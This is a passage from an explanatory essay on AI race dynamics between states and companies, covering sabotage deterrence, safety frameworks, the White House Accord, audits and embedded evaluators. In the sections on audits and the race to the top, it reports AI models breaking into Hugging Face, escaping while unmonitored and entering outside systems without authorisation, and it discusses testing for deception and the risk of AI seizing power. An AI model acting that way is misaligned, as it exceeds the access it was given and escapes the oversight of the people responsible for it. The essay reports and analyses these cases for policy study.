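Attacking a nuclear power's most valuable industry could start a war. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state might attack prematurely because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. The fear of war also makes the threat to attack harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to a nuclear response.

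The threat also goes against custom, since governments see training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States.

Threats of small attacks are more credible. Mueller thinks nuclear forces may deter a large strike on American or Chinese infrastructure, but not limited or ambiguous sabotage, especially if the attacker expects to escape blame. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter sabotage either, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI industry to ruin a stronger one. The sabotage that a state can credibly threaten under MAIM is therefore unlikely to stop a project, while threats of attacks that might stop one are hard to believe.

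Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics' objections apply to the race itself rather than to MAIM. They argue that a state that feared a rival's superintelligence would be tempted to attack with or without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give both sides warning and time to back down. They regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. MAIM did not create the temptation to attack, but a government that adopted it would prepare plans and weapons for attacking data centres, and a leader in a crisis is more likely to order an attack that is ready to go.

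MAIM's proponents also say that it does not require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage can stop a project, but the victim will still want to know who did it. If a large American training run failed because of faulty equipment a week after a Chinese warning, Washington might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

#### Leaving a restrained rival alone

Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes stopping will keep them safe. MAIM therefore needs a promise as well as a threat. A state that stays below the red line must believe that its rival will leave its data centres alone and is staying below the line too.

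The promise is hard to keep because MAIM requires both countries to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation. Vulnerable data centres could also be attacked for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might strike the other's AI sector to weaken it or force concessions.

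The treaty's history also shows that such an arrangement can end. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences. Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, says this seems to have encouraged Russia to develop weapons that could get around them, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. A country that started to protect its data centres might provoke a similar reaction, or even an attack before the protection was finished.

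Some RAND researchers recommend the opposite of MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience is the better policy if the main danger is a mistaken attack, because it reduces the temptation to attack. But it also protects reckless projects, which makes it the worse policy if the main danger is a project that only sabotage could stop.

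### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrents?

A country has much less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if its own nuclear weapons would still protect it after it lost the race. Fearon thinks they would. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country that used AGI to become several times richer would still find it very dangerous to invade a nuclear-armed rival, unless it could destroy almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or defend against them almost perfectly.

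The odds in a first strike favour the defender. Suppose the defender has 100 separate launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance against each launcher. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an operation in advance, so even a superintelligence could not be sure of the odds. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons at random. If AI made submarines detectable in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

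An attack on the communications that control nuclear weapons would avoid this arithmetic, because one success could disable many launchers at once. Fearon proposes isolating the control systems more strictly from outside networks. He also expects any damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before control was restored. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge, but he considers this fanciful. His case is strongest against attempts to find and destroy hidden weapons, and less certain against methods that nobody has thought of yet.

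He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve, because an enemy could overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver weapons by other means. Some AI advantages would still matter in fights over marginal territory, where a nuclear threat is less believable.

If Fearon is right, losing the race would be expensive and humiliating but would not end a nuclear power's independence, and attacking a rival's data centres to avoid losing would make little sense. But Rendall and colleagues warn that in an intense crisis, even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use their weapons. States that feared for their deterrents would also build more weapons or deploy them differently, which Fearon expects to create new risks.

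### When a state would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied three scenarios for RAND and concluded that preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They found it more likely that a state would attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that preventive attacks in general, including those short of war, are also unlikely.

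History offers some support for the low estimate. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. President Johnson decided against it, and China tested one in October 1964.

The decision to attack depends heavily on what leaders expect from AI. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks American domination would be as bad as a nuclear war. Suppose also that an attack on American data centres would halve the chance of domination but carry a 10% chance of nuclear war. Ignoring the possibility that both happen, the attack makes sense to that leader only if the chance of domination is above 20%. If the attack would cut that chance by only a fifth, the threshold rises to 50%. Doubts about whether sabotage would work therefore make MAIM a weaker deterrent, but they also make a preventive attack less tempting. Fearon's argument also makes an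 attack less tempting, because a leader who accepts it will think domination unlikely.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that officials in RAND's exercises who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive American response. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which regularly gives governments such explanations.

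A state that falls behind also has alternatives to war. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to steal the results and put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would then destroy what China wanted to copy. Only countries that can use what they steal have this option. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models.

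A close race makes a lasting monopoly less likely, which weakens the follower's reason to attack, but it also gives a leader that wants a monopoly very little time to stop its rivals. If Chinese companies were three to seven months behind when an American company built AGI, the United States would have only those months to stop them. Mueller expects armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely, so the United States would be attacking a nuclear power with mostly the same weapons it had before AGI.

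## Competition between AI companies

Competition between AI companies should be easier to manage than competition between states. An American company that fears a rival's progress cannot attack the rival's data centres, but it can ask the government to restrain them both, whereas the United States and China have no higher authority to ask. In practice, the leading American companies have relied mainly on voluntary promises, many of which depend on what their competitors do.

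### What can restrain a company

Some rules are binding, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how it complies with this law and with the European Union's code of practice. The fines are very small compared with the money at stake. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

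Customers prefer careful developers when carelessness would hurt them. A bank will avoid an AI agent that might delete its records, and may sue the developer if the agent deletes them. The threat of a lawsuit does much less to deter catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion.

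Staff and ideas also move between companies much more easily than between rival states. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Engineers who change jobs bring knowledge of what worked, which makes it harder for any company to gain a decisive advantage but keeps the race close. Researchers who think their employer is reckless can also leave, which gives them some influence that soldiers and weapons scientists usually lack.

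### Competition law

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem that governments don't have. American competition law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit output, whatever their justification. Courts judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Justice Department guidance applies this rule to qualifying joint ventures and to the development of standards, as Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

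An agreement that every model must pass the same hacking test would probably count as a standard, but an agreement to hold back the next model for six months looks more like limiting output, even if the motive is safety. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But his model has no prices or customer demand, so he can't use it to show that an exemption would be harmless.

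Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Two months later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared measure called perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so better models score lower. Companies would have to test their models on the same secret text, and the limit would not capture improvements from better tools or from later training on particular tasks.

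A government rule would remove most of the legal risk. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for a rule they could not legally adopt by private agreement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

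### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI made the best-known early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This "stop and assist" promise would have turned two racing teams into one, much like the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

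OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival deserved its help. When three companies are almost level, it is also unclear who should assist whom, and each could wait for the others to stop. OpenAI has since described cooperation more vaguely. In *Our principles*, it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before proceeding. OpenAI does not say there what would trigger this collaboration, nor does it promise to stop competing.

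In its safety framework, an AI developer describes which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards they would require. The frameworks of all three leading American companies have clauses about what happens if competitors take less care.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause on competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework, so this clause may change.

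In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind reasons that if similar models with few safeguards are already public, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It also states that some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". An earlier update (Google DeepMind, 2025) called on all leading developers to strengthen security together.

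Anthropic's policy changed the most. The original version, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

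The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls this a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy replaces the old pledge with three commitments. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

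| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near this level has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
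| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

### Support for restraint, or an excuse

A conditional promise suits a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back only if the other does. A company that promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did would probably lose customers and researchers to them. It also makes sense for a company to compare its model's risks with those of a competitor's model when the concern is misuse. If a criminal can already get help from an unguarded model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm.

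Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models works badly for loss of control, because a second system that escapes human control can add its own danger. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this. It lists competitors' models as a reason to accept the risk of deployment when the concern is misuse, but not when a model could automate AI research. In both cases, however, it allows the company to match its competitors' security for model weights.

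The companies also differ on what they must prove. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it can show that a competitor has been careless. Anthropic can go ahead unless it has strong evidence that it is clearly in the lead or that every competitor is careful. If it had five competitors near the frontier and were 80% confident, independently, that each was careful, it would be only 33% confident that all five were. With three American labs almost level, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay is likely to apply, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

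Evidence about competitors is scarce. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six companies weigh their risks against competitors' in this way, and warns that they may lack the information to confirm that another company's safeguards are weaker. A company that wanted to cut its own safeguards would also be the one judging whether the evidence allowed it. If several companies followed OpenAI's clause, each could keep its safeguards just above those of the least careful developer, so the weakest safeguards would still determine how strong the others were.

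Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead is the most useful of these clauses, because it would turn a lead into time for safety work. The others look more like permission to continue. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now put no value on any lab's safety promises. A company can abandon a conditional promise just as easily, so competitors have little reason to rely on one that nobody else can enforce.

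### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of leading models should establish:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
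- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise questions under competition law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal requirements, but its text leaves room for future laws. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it to reporters as only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

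The accord has no penalties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings. A competitor might therefore never learn that a signatory had failed an audit. No Chinese company signed, so the accord could not reassure an American lab that worries mainly about DeepSeek or Moonshot.

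The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. In his model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that reduces the danger enough, and the required reduction is 33 times as large when labs race as when a common rule binds them all. Most of the difference comes from fear of losing the commercial prize, which the accord does not address.

If audits made every lab raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still be the 54% mentioned earlier, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

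Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail too, because each lab would gain by breaking it. If one lab kept the pledge, its two competitors would cut capability research from 50% of their compute to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would leave each lab free to choose its speed.

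The model probably understates what audits could do. Each lab in it picks a research share once and keeps it, so no lab can stop because an auditor has found something alarming. Real companies do sometimes stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused its largest training run in August after one of its models broke into Hugging Face and the company found that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Auditors who could force or publicise such a decision would slow a lab down at the most dangerous moments, but the accord gives them no power to do either.

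### Auditors as monitors

Google would not let OpenAI's engineers inspect its unreleased models, but it might let an independent auditor inspect them and publish only the conclusions. Audits could therefore give competitors some assurance about each other without revealing trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information.

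One framework for auditing AI companies has four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that depend heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out significant deception. As of January 2026, the best audits had reached only the lowest level, and the top two were not yet feasible. A company that suspects a competitor of cheating needs something close to the highest level, so audits cannot yet support an agreement to slow down.

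Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

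OpenAI began a pilot of this kind in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo will send six people for four months and has the right to explain publicly what limited its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

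These projects may show whether OpenAI's models are safe, but Anthropic or Google would learn little from them about whether OpenAI had slowed down. Brundage and colleagues say auditors might examine how a company allocates its compute, which would be much better evidence of its pace. They also worry that a company that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one, so they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

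Auditors also need employees who will speak freely. The protocols for OpenAI's pilot include talking to employees. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting possible breaches of its safety policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. But Anthropic investigates these reports itself, so employees have to trust the company they are reporting.

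### Does a careful leader raise standards?

Some people in AI companies argue that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top" by showing that stronger safeguards are practical, so that competitors copy them to satisfy customers, staff and regulators. On this view, a company must stay near the front to have any influence. OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2018 charter, writing that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". But the same reasoning gives every company that considers itself careful a reason to race.

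Safety frameworks are the best evidence for the claim. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. Anthropic's example was only one of the causes. METR had introduced the idea, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise such frameworks.

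Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman promised them in September 2026 in response to a pledge by Anthropic, so the pledge seems to have influenced OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Companies have also weakened their safety commitments in imitation of each other, or at least for similar reasons. When OpenAI added its clause about competitors in 2025, it also stopped requiring tests for the risk that its models could spread disinformation. Critics complained about this change, according to Fortune (2025). Ten months later, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. A more careful policy has not prevented accidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases of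 Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents.

OpenAI's new monitoring is a good test because it requires much more compute. The company now checks its most capable models during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the compute required, so a 100-day training run would take about 120 days on the same chips. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after its own model escaped while unmonitored, rather than because a competitor had set an example.

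The record so far supports a weak version of the race to the top. A leading company can get others to publish policies and invite evaluators, which are relatively easy steps. Companies seem to adopt more burdensome precautions in response to accidents or legal requirements more than to a competitor's good example, and competition has helped to weaken the most burdensome promise, to stop development.

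### China as a lobbying argument

If no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals, the obvious remedy is a rule for all of them. Companies that want to avoid such rules can argue that regulation would help China. In its 2025 submission on the White House's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China repeatedly and asked the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

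AI and chip companies cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, argues that export controls encourage Chinese companies to develop their own. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and sells no chips, argues for tighter controls. Both may be sincere, but each recommends the policy that suits its business.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praised OpenAI for calling for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary, but urged it to align its public policy positions with its safety commitments. OpenAI's proposals in November for shared limits were a step in that direction, though they will mean more if the company also supports laws to enforce them.

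How far safety rules would help China depends on how much they slow American labs. Suppose a law imposed a 20% overhead on all compute used by American labs. If progress were proportional to compute, the labs would make ten months' progress each year instead of twelve. A lead of three to seven months could then disappear within two to four years if Chinese labs kept up their pace. But Chinese labs that depend partly on copying American models would slow down too. Rules on publishing audits or protecting employees who talk to auditors would cause almost no delay.

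## Does racing create risk whoever wins?

Opponents of rules that would slow American labs often argue that the worst outcome is for China to win. Critics of racing reply that an AI race is dangerous whichever country or company wins. Both could be right, since racing might make a catastrophe more likely and still be better than letting a much worse government win.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of racing, and of somebody winning. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals suspicious and makes safety rules look like too great a sacrifice. An actual race can lead developers to cut corners or governments to fight. A victory can be dangerous because of what the winner might do with so much power.

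The claim that racing is dangerous whoever wins means that the race itself creates more danger than there would be if the same technology arrived without one. A prediction that China would misuse its victory does not support this claim, and neither does a general fear of superintelligence. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, made an early version of the claim when it argued that falling behind was not the real danger for any country.

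### Three premises

The argument that racing creates risk whoever wins has three premises: competitors put a high value on being first, they can gain speed by taking less care, and a failure harms everyone, however careful they were. If all three hold, each competitor has a reason to take risks it would avoid if it had no rivals, and the losers also suffer from the winner's mistakes. Most of the formal models described earlier produce this result for hostile competitors, while the experiment with online players shows only that unsafe choices can spread.

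Competition makes models less safe only if making them safe takes extra time, staff or compute. If it took none, even a ruthless developer would take every precaution, because a catastrophe would ruin it too. Some safety work requires little sacrifice, since a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. But monitoring like OpenAI's takes extra compute, and a serious fault found in testing can take engineers months to fix.

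Even if technical safety took no extra time or money, other dangers would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AGI could cause a catastrophe. AI systems could seize power, people could misuse systems that obey them, a country could start a war to stop a rival, many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over control to AI because doing so benefits them. Perfectly obedient AI would directly prevent only the seizure of power. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%, and ruling out a seizure of power would cut it only to 19%. In practice the risks are linked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if an AI takeover were unrealistic, misuse might become more likely, presumably because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys. Laws, treaties and public debate would have to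 deal with much of the remaining risk, and a race leaves less time for them.

If safety work is slow but one developer has a ten-year lead, that developer can take its time however much it values winning, because rushing would not change who wins. The danger therefore requires both a valuable prize and a rival close enough for speed to matter. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when competitors are nearly level.

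The leader must also know how far ahead it is and expect that nobody will steal its work. Beliefs about the prize matter too. In slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh called AGI a speculative prospect and asked whether competition would change once it seemed imminent. By late 2026, several companies were behaving as if AGI was imminent.

A race can also be dangerous when both competitors are careful. Suppose two developers each value their own success at 1, the other's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. If both test thoroughly, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe 5% of the time. A developer that cuts its testing short has a 70% chance of beating one that doesn't, but if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe 10% of the time.

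If both test thoroughly, the outcome is worth 0.71 to each. If only one cuts its testing, it gets 0.77 and the other gets 0.60, so both cut, and each ends up with about 0.68. The danger doubles, and neither becomes more likely to win. Neither developer is reckless, and both would welcome a rule requiring thorough testing. They could then still compete through better chips and ideas without adding to this particular danger.

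The remaining premise, that a failure harms everyone, makes the danger independent of the winner. If a rushed AI system could hurt only the company that built it, losing to a careless company would not endanger a careful one. Many AI accidents do only this kind of limited harm, such as when an agent deletes its owner's records. The claim therefore applies best to the largest failures, such as a nuclear war or an AI system that escapes human control and spreads.

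Shared harm also gives rivals a reason to help each other while they compete. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American lab that discovered how to keep a superintelligence under control would have a similar reason to tell its Chinese competitors how.

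### A prize that brings its own dangers

Supporters of racing usually assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption and argue that it makes racing more dangerous. They say a country must avoid three dangers to win: war with a rival that foresees this advantage, loss of control of the AI, and the collapse of its own political system. They give no probabilities, but if a country had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each danger, its chance of avoiding all three would be only 51%.

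Their argument about control explains why a large prize and a large danger might go together. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere before anyone gained a decisive advantage, so such an advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, perhaps from AI that improves itself. Methods of control that worked on last month's system might then fail on this month's, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Failure would also do more harm, because an AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's.

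The political danger is less familiar. A superintelligence that could dominate other countries would also give enormous power at home to the people in charge of it, who might be company managers, the head of a government project or a few security officials. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Any winner would face this problem, but a race makes it worse, because a project that has to be fast and secret is hard for courts, legislators or the public to supervise.

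This argument is a good reply to people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. It applies much less to a country that wants better AI for its factories and armed forces and expects its rivals to keep up. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. They suggest imagining AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. To get far enough ahead, a country would have to prevent rivals from copying, stealing or sabotaging its work. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap, but it would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI, and a government that lost control could not use its advantage.

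They present their case as a series of changes to a payoff table, ending with the ordinary stag hunt that appeared earlier.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

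The game remains a prisoner's dilemma when the dangers of racing are counted, because racing alone still has the highest payoff. It stops being one only when doubts about the prize and the benefits of cooperation are counted too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could also have lowered the payoff for racing alone, since a country with no competitor can still lose control of its AI.

With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees at least a 33% chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to holding back alone, which lowers the required confidence to 11%. Neither pair measured these values, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely much on anything but their order.

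Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to do so. They take no position on what a country should do if a rival were certain to race. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open. That evidence still suggests restraint by the Chinese government, but it is weaker evidence of restraint by companies in either country.

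### Using a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. He wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. In his view, the United States could give up part of its lead to make AI safe, especially during an intelligence explosion, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

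The example of the ten-year lead supports part of this. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still come first, while one that is a week ahead cannot. But racing may not produce a longer lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If it doubles its speed for a year and China does not respond, its lead grows to 18 months. If China doubles its speed too, it can make up the original six-month gap in three months, so the American lead leaves half as much time for safety as before.

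The leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has promised global dominance in AI but shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right aims. Anthropic has promised to use a clear lead for safety, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. A company also loses a month of sales for each month it delays.

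A developer's willingness to stop also affects the value of safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's capabilities stay within the range the developer knows how to control. Tests can indicate that the next model will exceed that range, but this helps only if the developer can delay the model.

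Some supporters of racing answer that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them, and that those models can do some of the research. Both points have merit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. A developer would therefore learn more about safety by reaching a useful level of capability and staying there for a while, which is difficult with a rival close behind.

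Katzke and Futerman add that a long lead could provoke a preventive attack, and that a superintelligence project would probably be too large to hide. The leader might therefore have to choose between a short lead, which leaves too little time for safety, and a long one, which makes war more likely. This problem is less serious if rivals doubt that any lead could be decisive, but that doubt also weakens Aschenbrenner's reason for racing.

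Aschenbrenner is right that a safety-minded leader would be less dangerous with a long lead than with a short one. His argument that racing would create a long lead is less convincing, because it depends on the rival not speeding up.

### Faster development and clarity

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make the world more stable. She thinks the greatest danger is in the long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell their rivals' capabilities or intentions. Faster progress would shorten that period, and AGI could then help prevent crises, for instance by forecasting how a rival would respond to a blockade.

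Suppose that each year of uncertainty carries a 2% chance of a major war. The total chance is 33% over 20 years and 18% over ten. Halving that period would therefore be a large benefit if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if racing raised the yearly risk to 4%, the chance of war over ten years would be 34%, about the same as over 20 years at 2%.

Kreps recommends faster development that rivals can observe. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of training, even if model details stay secret. A race makes such openness less likely, because a competitor that reveals a successful method helps others copy it. Kreps acknowledges that a country may be at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival is secretive.

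Unlike the danger of a war caused by uncertainty, the danger of losing control comes mainly from building more capable systems, so building them sooner does not avoid it and leaves less time to prepare. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, but many experts now expect it within a decade, so speeding up would now remove fewer years of uncertainty. The chapter therefore makes a stronger case for openness than for speed.

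In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, treats speed as the problem. He points out that companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, while by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods explain some of the change, but Brundage attributes some of it to competition.

### The fear of a worse winner

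Someone who accepts all of these dangers might still want to race if the rival's victory would be terrible enough. Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, because superintelligence could give a government enormous powers of coercion and manipulation.

Suppose a government values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. If it holds back, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and it wins 40% of the time when a catastrophe does not happen. Holding back is then worth

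0.95 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.665

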